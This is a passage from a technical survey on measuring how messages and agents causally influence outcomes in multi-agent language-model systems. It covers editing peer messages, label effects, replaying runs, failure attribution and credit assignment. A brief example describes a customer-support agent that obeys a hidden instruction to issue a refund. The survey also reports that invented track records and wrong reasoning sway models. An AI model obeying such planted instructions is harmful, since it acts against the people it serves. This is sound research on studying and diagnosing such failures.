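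A researcher who can edit the message can send it with the reasoning, the final answer, both or neither. Let Y(r, a) be the receiver's outcome, where r is 1 if the message includes the reasoning and a is 1 if it includes the final answer. The effect of the reasoning alone is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), that of the answer alone is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), and that of the whole message is Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0). The same receiver gets all four versions with the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for all four. The researcher still has to assume that each edit changes only the intended part. But deleting the reasoning also makes the message much shorter, and reasoning without its last line may still reveal the answer.

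### Adding the reasoning to an answer

In *Beyond Final Accuracy*, Li and colleagues compared the effect of seeing only a peer's final answer with that of seeing its full solution. Three copies of Qwen3-4B first solved each question alone, and every revision started from these fixed solutions. The researchers paired each copy, as receiver, with each of the other two, as peer, giving six pairings per question. The receiver saw its own earlier solution either alone, with the peer's final answer, or with the peer's full written solution.

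Among receivers with a wrong first answer and a peer whose answer was right, the correction rate is the share that ended with the right answer. Among receivers with a right first answer and a peer whose answer was wrong, the preservation rate is the share that kept the right answer. MedQA, the first benchmark in the table, consists of medical exam questions.

| Benchmark | Message | Correction | Preservation |
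|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | None | 6.9% | 98.3% |
| MedQA | Answer only | 38.8% | 80.2% |
| MedQA | Full text | 80.2% | 42.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | None | 8.2% | 92.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer only | 38.8% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Full text | 80.6% | 34.7% |
| GSM8K | None | 13.0% | 92.4% |
| GSM8K | Answer only | 39.1% | 70.7% |
| GSM8K | Full text | 51.1% | 52.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | None | 14.0% | 96.5% |
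| GPQA-Diamond | Answer only | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Full text | 74.6% | 47.4% |

On MedQA, adding the reasoning doubled the correction rate and nearly halved the preservation rate. Correction also rose and preservation fell on the other benchmarks, although the rise in correction on GSM8K could be due to chance. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern on the two benchmarks where the researchers tested it. In a small programming test, however, full solutions raised the number of corrections from 16 to 21 out of 28 compared with no message, while preservation stayed at 26 out of 28.

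This design uses every pair with one right and one wrong agent twice, once with each agent as the receiver, so both rates cover the same questions and the same pairs of solutions. If receivers switched to their peer's answer with a fixed probability, regardless of what that answer was, they would correct wrong answers and abandon right ones equally often. On MedQA with full text, 80.2% of wrong receivers became right and 57.8% of right receivers became wrong. Differences in question difficulty cannot explain this 22-point gap, so receivers did favour right answers to some extent.

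With answers alone, the gap was 19 points. Adding the reasoning made receivers switch much more often, but the experiment gives no clear evidence that it made them better at deciding when to switch. The two gaps differ by 3.4 points, with an interval from −8.6 to +15.5.

A bare answer might have the same effect as the full message, only weaker. Li and colleagues checked this by calculating what would happen if receivers got the full text at random some of the time and no message otherwise. On MedQA, sending the full text 32% of the time would match the preservation rate for answers alone and give a correction rate of 30.6%. The actual correction rate with answers alone was about 8 points higher, but the interval for this difference includes zero, as it does on the other three benchmarks.

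The balance also depends on what the receiver is told to do with a message. The main instruction was to change an answer only after finding a concrete error or better-supported evidence. An alternative instruction was to check the peer's claims against the problem, then check the receiver's own, and answer from the claims that survived. With full text on MedQA, the alternative lowered correction from 80.2% to 56.9% and raised preservation from 42.2% to 67.2%. The average of the two rates barely changed, from 61.2% to 62.1%.

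These comparisons measure the combined effect of added reasoning and added length. On MedQA, the full text averaged 518 tokens, while an answer-only message was a single letter.

### From the two rates to accuracy

Correction and preservation cover only the cases where the two agents differ in correctness. To get overall accuracy, Li and colleagues add the cases where both start wrong or both start right:

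accuracy = w₀₁ × correction + w₁₀ × preservation + w₀₀ × recovery + w₁₁ × joint preservation.

Each w is the share of cases of one type, with the receiver's initial correctness given first and the peer's second (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Recovery is the share of receivers that end right when both agents began wrong, and joint preservation is the share that stay right when both began right. The MedQA counts come from the 120 questions that at least one of the three agents initially got wrong:

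| First answers | Cases | Right with no message | Right with full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver wrong, peer right | 116 | 8 | 93 |
| Receiver right, peer wrong | 116 | 114 | 49 |
| Both wrong | 436 | 11 | 2 |
| Both right | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| All | 720 | 185 (25.7%) | 196 (27.2%) |

Full text produced 85 more right answers in the first row but 65 fewer in the second and 9 fewer in the third, a net gain of 11 answers, or 1.5 percentage points. All three agents were right from the start on the other 180 questions in the benchmark. If messages do no harm there, the gain over the whole benchmark is 0.6 points.

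The identity holds for any set of cases, but changing the weights can reverse which message gives higher accuracy. Suppose a strong receiver works with a weaker peer, and the receiver is right in three-quarters of the cases where exactly one of them is right. If the MedQA rates carried over, accuracy in those cases would be 75.4% with no message, 69.8% with answers alone and 51.7% with full text. If the peer were right in three-quarters of them instead, accuracy would be 29.7%, 49.1% and 70.7%. As with the drafts in the previous section, how much to pass on depends on which agent is more likely to be right.

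### Smaller shifts, measured in logits

Counting changed answers misses any influence too weak to change one. Batra and colleagues therefore measured how far a message moved the receiver's preference between its own previous answer, X, and the peer's answer, Y:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X).

Here p is the probability that the model gives an option when it has to choose immediately. m is measured in logits, the natural logarithm of odds. A value of zero means both answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds in favour of the peer's answer by about 2.7.

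They compared four versions of the message in first-round debates where at least one peer disagreed with the receiver. One contained the peers' full responses, one only their final-answer lines, one everything except those lines, and one nothing from the peers. The next table gives the average shifts for Qwen3.5-9B. As an example, the last column shows what each shift would do to a receiver that is choosing between two answers and initially gives the peer's answer a 20% chance.

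| Message | Shift in logits | Chance of the peer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from peers | 0 | 20% |
| Answer only | 0.59 | 31% |
| Reasoning only | 1.31 | 48% |
| Full response | 1.95 | 64% |

The same shift matters less for a receiver that is nearly certain. If the receiver starts with a 1% chance of giving the peer's answer, the full response raises that chance to just under 7%, so an average shift in logits does not measure how many answers change.

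Batra and colleagues calculate the reasoning share as 1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31), or 69%, with an interval of 67–72%. This is a share of the whole message's effect only if the separate effects of the answer and the reasoning add up to it. For Qwen they nearly do, since they sum to 1.90 and the full response shifted the preference by 1.95. For Llama-3.1-8B, the sum was 0.69 logits smaller than the full response's effect, which suggests that an answer and its reasoning reinforce each other. For Gemma-4-E4B, the sum was 0.43 logits larger, as would happen if the answer and reasoning partly duplicated each other.

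When the parts do not add up to the full effect, each part's share depends on the order in which they are counted, as in the entropy identity discussed earlier. The published share for reasoning in Gemma is 60%. We calculate from the full effect of 5.23 logits that reasoning accounts for about 65% if counted first and 57% if counted after the answer. Reasoning has the larger share in either order, so this conclusion does not require the parts to add up exactly.

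However, the label "reasoning only" is too strong. The researchers removed only the final-answer line, and a written solution usually states or implies its conclusion earlier. In the cube problem, for example, algebra ending in "the sum is 31" reveals that the answer is D. The 69% is therefore the share for everything before the final line, including the conclusion wherever the reasoning reveals it. An experiment could better isolate the effect of the reasoning by cutting it off before the conclusion appears.

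### Four presentations of one wrong answer

A long message might persuade a receiver because it looks like an argument, even if it says nothing about the question. Hao and colleagues tested this by having a single peer present the same wrong answer in four ways. The peer gave the answer alone, asserted that it was correct, added generic text, or added plausible but wrong reasoning about the question. One of the generic texts argues that the answer "fits the overall context of the question", which could apply to any option. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer:

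| Presentation | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

For GPT-4o, the assertion made no detectable difference, but replacing it with generic text raised adoption by 13.4 points (interval 7.8 to 19.6). The same replacement lowered adoption by 12.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and hardly changed it for Qwen3-Plus. Wrong reasoning about the question was more persuasive than generic text for all three models, by 8.8 points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0 for Qwen3-Plus.

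The messages also differed in length. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion, and the specific reasoning was about 100 tokens longer than the generic text. A longer message is not always more persuasive, since the generic text made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the answer. But length could account for part of the difference in effect between the generic text and the specific reasoning, and a fairer comparison would make the two equal in length.

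All the models received the 500 easily swayed cases described earlier. Because these cases came from GPT-4o's own debates, its higher figures don't show that it is generally easier to mislead than the other two.

The effect of generic text was also unstable. In the second version of the experiment, which used other materials and new calls, generic text raised GPT-4o's adoption rate by only 2 points over the answer alone, and specific reasoning raised it by a further 12.2. Results were similar in a third test on 145 cases, where generic text added 2.1 points over the assertion alone and specific reasoning added a further 22.1. The evidence that question-specific reasoning persuades is therefore stronger than the evidence that generic text does.

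### The same words from a different source

Researchers can also keep the content the same and change who appears to have written it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* presented answers either as neutral "candidate answer text" or as the views of six named people. Another condition repeated the neutral text six times, which separates the effect of repetition from that of attribution. Agents then revised their short written answers, and AI judges that could not see the peer messages rated the revised answers from 1 to 5.

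Repetition changed the average rating by no more than 0.02 points on any of three benchmarks. Attributing the text to people lowered it by 0.07 to 0.15 points, and giving one of those people a title such as "team leader" lowered it by a further 0.03 to 0.04. These effects are small. Without an answer key, the same kind of judges rated known right answers only 1.59 points higher than known wrong ones, and the largest attribution effect is about a tenth of that gap. Attribution also changed several things at once, including the names, the first-person wording and the apparent number of speakers.

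A more basic label marks which text is the receiver's own. Batra and colleagues swapped the receiver's previous response with a peer's, so that each appeared word for word under the other's label. The "own" label shifted preference towards the labelled text by 0.75 logits for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma. Moving the receiver's slot to another position in the prompt shifted preference by at most 0.03 logits.

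Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed the labels and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied cases where a receiver disagreed with its only peer. On a set of medical questions with labels, Qwen2.5-32B took the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. The gap between the two shares fell from 60.8 to 2.4 percentage points, so the labels contributed 58.4 points in the peer's favour. The labels favoured the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

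The choice of models cannot fully explain the conflict, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. In the label-removal experiment, labels moved this model towards the peer on all four benchmarks. The studies also measured the effect at different times. Batra and colleagues recorded an immediate preference, whereas Choi and colleagues used the receiver's answer after it had written a full response. Removing labels can also change the task, from reconsidering one's own answer to choosing between two anonymous ones. An experiment that exchanged and removed labels within the same prompts, and measured both the immediate and the final answer, would show which difference matters.

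In the anonymous condition, if the agents are copies of one model and cannot tell which solution is theirs, they should choose each equally often on average, giving a difference of zero. The observed values ranged from −0.157 to +0.111, which could be due to sampling error, the order of the solutions or recognition of familiar wording. The smaller label effects, some below 0.1, are therefore uncertain, but the effect of 0.584 is far outside this range.

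For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, removing labels also reduced harmful influence much more than helpful influence. The rate at which receivers abandoned right answers for wrong ones fell by 64.3%, while the correction rate fell by only 14.9%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the instruction to verify claims did not produce such a difference.

### A good record against a good title

Labels can also describe how trustworthy a peer is. Batra and colleagues introduced the peer as a tenured professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. All descriptions had the same number of tokens, so length could not affect the comparison.

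| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| From poor to strong record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

The figures are shifts towards the peer's answer, measured in logits. Track record mattered more than status in every model, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. But the effect of status varied too much between models for us to conclude that language models in general ignore titles.

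Descriptions of a peer's track record could have a larger effect than descriptions of its status only because they change the model's internal state more. To test this, the researchers copied the internal state produced by one description into a run with another, and scaled the changes for track record and status to the same size. Track record still had 3.7 times the effect of status in Qwen, 14.3 times in Llama and 1.4 times in Gemma.

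Relying on a track record is sensible if the record is real. The researchers invented the record in this experiment and the models responded to it, so a false claim about a track record could have the same influence in a working system.

### Before the receiver writes any reasoning

A message can also affect the receiver's answer directly, or indirectly by changing the reasoning that the receiver writes before answering. Batra and colleagues investigated this by making receivers choose an option before they wrote anything, then comparing each choice with the answer that the receiver had reached in the full run.

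Among responses that changed the previous answer, the immediate choice already matched the new answer in 65.4% of cases for Qwen, 52.4% for Llama and 48.5% for Gemma. When agents changed their answers without seeing peers, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%. In many debates, then, the reasoning a receiver writes after reading its peers leads to an answer it would have given without that reasoning, though a transcript can make the reasoning look like the cause of the change.

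The written reasoning may still have an effect. About a third of Qwen's changes after debate, and about half of Gemma's, were not yet visible in the immediate choice. Even where the immediate and final answers match, different reasoning might have led the receiver to a different one. To measure that, a researcher would have to replace the receiver's reasoning and let the receiver finish its response.

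In one control, the researchers gave Qwen its own reasoning about a different question and then made it choose an answer immediately. The gap between debate and private revision shrank from 43 points to 4.6, which they interpret as evidence that unrelated reasoning removes the effect. But most of the change came from the private condition, where the rate of matching the changed answer rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while in debate it fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%. The unrelated text may have made the receivers less likely to keep their previous answers, and so more likely to choose the changed answer. With neutral filler of the same length, the gap stayed about the same, at 47 points.

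The researchers also traced how the peer's message reaches the answer inside the model. A language model uses attention to draw on information from earlier tokens while processing a later one. The researchers blocked attention from every position after the message to the text of the disagreeing peers, and compared the result with replacing that text with neutral filler. The block removed 132% of the peer effect in Llama and 117% in Gemma. A figure above 100% means that blocking the message reduced the preference for the peer's answer more than replacing it did. These results mainly confirm that the method works, because a complete block should remove the whole effect in a model that passes information between positions only through attention.

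Blocking attention only at the position where the model chooses its answer removed about 20–30% of the effect. Most of the influence therefore passes through positions between the message and the answer, which relay information about the peer's response.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the complete attention block removed only 80% of the peer's influence. Only 8 of the model's 32 layers use ordinary attention, and the other 24 carry information forward in a running summary that the block does not affect. An analysis based only on attention would therefore miss about a fifth of the peer's influence in this model, but editing the message would capture all of it.

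## Replaying a run with one contribution changed

Editing a message shows how one receiver reacts to one text. But in many systems the agents do different jobs, and a contribution passes through several of them before it affects the outcome. In a team that writes software, one agent may turn a request into requirements, another may choose the data structures and a third may write the code. If the program fails its tests, a developer may want to know whether the choice of data structures caused the failure. A replay repeats the run from just before that choice, using different data structures.

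### Restoring the state and regenerating the rest

A replay has five steps:

1. Restore the state of the run just before the contribution in question.
2. Let the run continue unchanged, and check that it matches the original.
3. Restore the same state again and change one agent's output.
4. Generate every later step afresh, including the other agents' replies and the results of tool calls.
5. Compare the outcomes of the two continuations.

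In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) count files, running processes and random number generators as part of a run's state, along with the transcript. They restored 24 saved states from a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random, and continued each one with a scripted policy instead of a language model. Although the restored copies had the same seed as the original run, they diverged from it in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had left out how far the random number generator had advanced, and saving its position made every continuation match the original run. The final score never changed in this test, but a language model might react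 to a tool failure less predictably than a script.

Editing a transcript and looking only at the next response skips the fourth step. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured the effect of messages with and without regenerating later play. They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of simple games and recorded how often agents switched moves from one round to the next. Letting agents send each other a message before every move cut switching by 73.5 percentage points for a Granite model and 83.2 for a Qwen model.

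The researchers then recalculated the probability of each move in recorded games with messages, removing the current message but leaving the earlier rounds unchanged. The current message lowered Qwen's expected switching by only 12.9 points and did not detectably lower Granite's. This comparison leaves out the influence of earlier messages, which had already shaped the recorded moves, and any effect a changed move would have had on later rounds. Someone who relied on it alone might conclude that communication had no effect on Granite.

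Editing only the transcript can also leave an agent in a situation that would never arise. If a coding agent has damaged a file, deleting the mistake from its history does not repair the file. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark on which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from a correctly reset code repository, but 36.5% when they inherited the repository from earlier work. To measure the full effect of a mistake, a researcher has to replay the run from before it happened or change both the history and the files.

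### Finding the step that made a run fail

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Who&When*, a benchmark from 2025, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone would turn failure into success. *ReCast* (2026) describes this as a replay, in which the history before the step stays fixed and the system runs again from the corrected action. *ReCast* also notes that other steps may contain errors.

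Many attribution methods have a language model read the transcript and name the step to blame, without replaying the run with that step corrected. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, puts the best accuracy of such judges on *Who&When* at about 14%. High scores on other tests can be misleading. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a finding that blaming the final step of every run could score 67–96% on existing collections, but would do little better than chance on failures whose decisive step a replay can confirm.

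*ReplayRCA* counts a diagnosis as right if the corrected run succeeds. This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion, but it only shows that the correction was enough to make the run succeed. A correction that contains the solution to the whole task would work at almost any step, including steps where nothing had gone wrong. *CausalFlow* (2026) reduces this problem by looking for the smallest repairs that succeed.

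Shah's method has the same agent redo a step, regenerates everything after it, and repeats this many times, so it needs no corrected answer. In one of Shah's examples, a customer-support agent looks up an order, decides to obey a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and issues it. Redoing the harmless lookup can prevent the refund, because the agent then makes the later decision again. Shah therefore selects the latest step that still changes the outcome when redone.

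This rule can select a different step from the one in *Who&When*. Suppose one agent writes a wrong requirement and a reviewer later fails to notice it. *Who&When* selects the requirement, the earliest step whose correction would help, while this rule selects the review, the latest step where a redraw would help. Both steps affected the outcome, and replays alone cannot establish which deserves the blame.

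### Minimal changes that break working code

Actual causation is about the causes of an event that has already happened. Under the definition in *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), something is an actual cause if it and the outcome both occurred, changing it would have prevented the outcome (perhaps with certain other facts held fixed), and no smaller part of it would have been enough. In the paper's example, a team has to write a stable sort, which keeps equal items in their original order. One agent chooses quicksort, which is not stable, and another works out the steps. Changing the choice of algorithm fixes the program, but changing only the steps may not, so the choice is the cause.

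Lyu and colleagues applied this idea to MetaGPT, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company. They divided the agents' intermediate output into twelve features, such as the problem statement, the data structures and the programming language. For each problem that MetaGPT had solved, they had a language model write a plausible error into one feature, then ran the system again. If the code still worked, they tried errors in several features at once, up to five, with at most 100 runs per problem. They were looking for minimal combinations, which are sets of errors that break the code when no smaller subset does.

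In all twelve model-benchmark pairings, the problem statement and the data structures were among the five most important features. The programming language mattered mostly in combination with other features. Only 21.2% of the minimal combinations that included the language contained no other feature, so tests that change one feature at a time would have missed the other 78.8%.

The ranking measures how much damage an inserted error does, not how often agents make such errors. An error in the problem statement gives the team a different task, so this feature unsurprisingly ranks highly, even if agents rarely get it wrong. Chance failures can also lead to false causes in the search results. If a run with a harmless change failed 1% of the time, 100 such runs per problem would produce at least one false cause for 63% of problems. Lyu and colleagues set the temperature to zero and found consistent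 rankings over three runs, which makes the rankings more credible but does not confirm each combination.

Their repair experiment is a more direct test. They took 216 failed runs, clarified and expanded the three top-ranked features, and ran the system again. This fixed 73.6% of the failures. The same treatment fixed 27.8% with three random features, 36.6% with the earliest three and 39.4% with the longest three. Some failed runs would succeed on any second attempt, but this would happen with random features too, so it cannot explain the 46-point advantage of the top-ranked features over random ones.

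### What takes the agent's place

A replay without an agent has to put something in its place, even if only silence, and the agent's measured contribution depends on the choice. Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, replaces an agent with one that acts at random. The agent's credit is

φᵢ = Y(actual) − Y(agent i acts at random),

with the second term averaged over several simulations. Weinberg tested the method on four small tasks without language models. In one, two agents crossed a grid and scored 7.69 on average. The score fell to 2.82 with a random replacement for the first agent and to 2.36 with one for the second, so their credits were 4.87 and 5.33. In a traffic task, all three agents that controlled the lights had negative credit, because random switching did better than their strategy. Compared with lights on a fixed timer, they might have looked better or worse.

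*MACIE* simulates each replacement in a statistical model fitted to the log instead of rerunning the real task, so its results depend on that model being accurate for situations the log may not contain. Hidden confounders can also bias the results, as in the analyses of logs described earlier.

A perfect replacement measures how much an agent's shortcomings cost the group. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, used one to find out why some groups of agents share information badly. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, many of them in other agents' hands. Sending information cost nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximize the group's revenue. A group could still do badly because its agents did not ask for what they needed or because they did not send what others asked for. The researchers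 therefore automated first one side of the exchange and then the other. The table shows output as a percentage of what a perfect procedure achieved on both sides:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |

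Gemini-2.5-Flash did far better when the software asked on its behalf, so its main weakness was asking. The problem for o3 was sending information. A separate experiment supports this, since a small bonus for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output.

The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Automating its requests should have helped or made no difference, but output fell by two-thirds. In ordinary runs, o3-mini answered 94.6% of the requests it received. The automated requests may have changed how it behaved, for example by being far more numerous, so the 17.2% does not measure how willing it is to share in an ordinary run. Replacing one side of an exchange also changes what the other side has to deal with, and the two effects need not add up to the group's original shortfall. These results are averages over five runs per model, so they do not identify the cause of any single failure.

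### When either agent would have been enough

Suppose a group's answer is right if agent A or agent B mentions a key fact, and both mention it. If we replay the run with only one of them removed, the answer is still right. Leave-one-out credit, which is the outcome with everyone minus the outcome without one agent, is therefore zero for both. This correctly predicts that the group can do without either agent alone, but it does not mean that the group can do without both.

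The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, imagines the agents joining the group one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order. If A joins first, A adds 1 and B adds nothing. If B joins first, it is the other way round. Each therefore gets 1/2. In general, for n agents,

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all groups without agent i and v(S) is the outcome when only the agents in S contribute. The values always add up to the total effect of the whole group. They are a way of dividing credit, though, and not the effect of any single change. Removing A never lowers the outcome by half.

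Now suppose the answer is right only if both agents contribute. The table compares the two cases, with figures for each agent:

| Measure | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if this agent alone is missing | 0 | 1 |
| Gain if this agent alone takes part | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley value is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether an agent is redundant or indispensable. It also shrinks as the number of redundant agents grows. If ten agents all mentioned the fact, each would get 1/10.

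The last row comes from the theory of actual causation. When either agent alone is enough to produce the answer, the smallest change that spoils it is silencing both, so the pair is the cause. An agent's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other contributions that would have to change before its own mattered. Here k is 1, so each agent's responsibility is 1/2. Lyu and colleagues' importance score penalizes larger combinations more heavily and would give each agent 1/4.

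These differences can lead to mistakes in practice. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents its training method as based on Shapley values, but it gives worker agents leave-one-out credit, which would be zero for both A and B. *MACIE* measures two agents' synergy by subtracting their individual credits from their joint effect. With leave-one-out credits, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 when either agent is enough and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when both are needed. Weinberg reads positive values as cooperation and negative ones as interference or redundancy, which is backwards in these two cases.

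Leave-one-out credits can also add up to more than the total effect. Shah simulated runs that fail only if two steps both go wrong, starting from one in which both had. The published total implies that each step has a 30% chance of going wrong again when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of failure falls from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 30%. These effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, but redrawing both steps lowers the chance of failure by only 0.91. Shah's estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of that total.

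### Repeating a replay or reusing its luck

A single replay can end differently by chance. Suppose a better plan raises a team's chance of success from 45% to 55%. If we run the team once with each plan, the outcomes will differ about half the time, and in 40% of those cases only the run with the worse plan will succeed. Averaging many replays solves this, but it would take about 800 runs with each plan to bring the standard error of the difference down to 2.5 percentage points.

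Another option is to use the same random numbers in both runs, a technique called common random numbers. Software can choose a token by adding a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, every token has the same chance of being picked as in ordinary sampling. A second run with the same numbers then tends to pick the same tokens wherever its probabilities are similar. In the example, perfectly shared randomness would make the outcomes differ in only 10% of pairs, always in favour of the better plan.

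Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, used this method to assign credit to the decisions of a single agent that answers questions with a search tool. If D is the difference in outcome between the original run and its replay, then

Var(D with shared luck) = (1 − ρ) × Var(D with independent luck),

where ρ measures how strongly the shared luck makes the two outcomes move together. Compared with independent replays, shared luck reduced the proportion of decisions with credit of the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%.

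Even if both runs start from the same seed, one extra word in one of them shifts every later random number to a different place in the text. Surio and colleagues therefore tied each number to a turn, a line and a position within the line. In a group of agents, each number would also have to be tied to an agent. The method requires tools that always return the same result for the same request, and control over the sampling software, which commercial interfaces rarely allow.

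Using the same random draws in both versions of a run does not always reduce variance. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) gives a counterexample, and the reduction can fail if the same draw helps one version and harms the other. Even when sharing draws reduces variance, many replays may be necessary. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, replayed the decisions of eight simulated firefighting units under identical random events. For one set of trained agents, 256 replays of each action were too few to rank a unit's twenty options reliably.

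They were still enough to expose a large error in a common shortcut. Models trained to predict the team's results explained about 90% of the variance, but their estimates of individual actions' credit were 9 to 42 times too large.

Averaging over more replays does not generally correct for a badly restored state either, because the replays differ systematically from the situation they are supposed to reproduce (*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, 2026).

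### What a claim about one run requires

Repeated replays can show that a different plan would probably have succeeded from a given state. The claim that the original plan caused this particular failure is stronger, because it concerns what would have happened if the plan had changed but the chance events in that run had stayed the same.

In the first section's example, a message raised the receiver's chance of being right from 40% to 80%, and the share of right answers that depended on the message could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. The receiver's luck can be represented by a random number u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one possible mechanism, the receiver is right without the message if u is below 0.4 and right with it if u is below 0.8, so half of the right answers given with the message depended on it. In another, the receiver is right without the message if u is above 0.6 and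 right with it if u is below 0.8, so three-quarters of the right answers given with the message depended on it. Both mechanisms produce the same success rates, so independent replays cannot distinguish them, however many are run.

A claim about one run therefore needs an assumption about how the random draws carry over to the changed run. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) assumes the Gumbel method described above, which has a property called counterfactual stability, meaning that the original token stays if a change makes it more likely relative to its alternatives. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies the same assumption to existing texts by inferring random numbers that could have produced them. When there are only two possible answers, this assumption leads to the first mechanism and the 50% figure. *Abstract Counterfactuals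 for Language Model Agents* (2025) warns that such methods always make the observed token more likely in the counterfactual text, which can make a change look less influential than it would under another assumption.

Researchers who save the random numbers during the original run do not have to infer them, but they still have to decide how to reuse them once the texts differ. They can tie the numbers to turns or to a running count of tokens. Surio and colleagues prove that the average effect is the same either way, but a single replay can end differently, so the conclusion about one run can depend on this choice.

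The other requirements are easier to check. An unchanged replay must reproduce the original run exactly. Researchers must also state what replaced the contribution and, if agents duplicated each other's work, which definition of a cause they are using. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. Researchers can still estimate how much a change alters the chance of success from a restored state, provided they run both the changed and unchanged continuations repeatedly.

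## Many rounds, group decisions and the unit of analysis

Most multi-agent systems run for several rounds and end with a group decision. The effect of a single message does not predict the outcome of a whole conversation, because an answer that changes in one round becomes a message in the next. It also does not predict the group's decision, because many changes to individual answers do not change the result of the vote.

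### From one reply to a group decision

The agent from the earlier examples is right on 90% of easy true-or-false questions and 30% of hard ones. A majority vote over the first answers of three copies is right on 97.2% of the easy questions and 21.6% of the hard ones. If every outvoted agent adopts the majority's answer after reading its peers' answers, individual accuracy rises by 7.2 points on the easy questions and falls by 8.4 points on the hard ones. An experiment on single receivers would therefore find large effects in both directions, but the vote would stay the same on every question, because agents that switch only add to the existing majority.

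When agents exchange answers repeatedly, each round can add less accuracy than the one before. Suppose two agents disagree and one of them is right. In each round, both read the other's latest answer at the same time. If they still disagree, the wrong agent switches with a probability of 60% and the right one with a probability of 40%. One exchange raises their average accuracy from 50% to 60%. Three exchanges raise it to 67%, rather than the 80% that three equal gains would give, because agents that already agree don't switch. Further rounds would never raise it above about 69%.

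This calculation assumes that agents respond the same way in every round, which is doubtful. When Batra and colleagues ran twelve-round debates, 70–90% of groups, depending on the model, made no changes after the first round of debate.

The effect of a message can also depend on whether it stays in the prompt. In *Boundary_Sync* (Liu, 2026), five GPT-4o agents with different personas repeatedly judged gender stereotypes about occupations, and in some rounds the prompt included the other agents' average judgement. Over whole runs, their judgements shifted about 20% less than those of isolated agents. In a variant, the shifts shrank when the prompt included the average and grew again as soon as it was removed. When the average was included in every round, the shifts fell almost to zero within ten rounds. The prompt also repeated the agent's own earlier judgement, which could have steadied its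 answers without any peer influence, so Liu treats the 20% as an upper bound. With three agents instead of five, the shifts were about 14% larger than in isolation, but this estimate has no interval.

### Interference and exposure

Ordinary experiments assume that a unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment, and interference breaks this assumption. Suppose a researcher tests an instruction to check arithmetic by giving it to four of the eight agents in each debate. Agents are right 60% of the time when none of them has the instruction. In the experiment, the instructed agents are right 76% of the time and the others 66%. The two groups differ by only 10 points, even though the instructed agents gained 16, because the others gained 6 from reading better messages.

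With eight agents, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which ones get the instruction, and each agent could have a different potential outcome for each. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, reduce this number with an exposure mapping, a function f(z, θᵢ) where z lists every agent's treatment and θᵢ describes agent i, for example by listing whose messages it reads. If two treatment lists give agent i the same exposure, its potential outcome must also be the same. For example, a mapping that records whether the agent has the instruction and how many of its seven peers do leaves 16 exposures.

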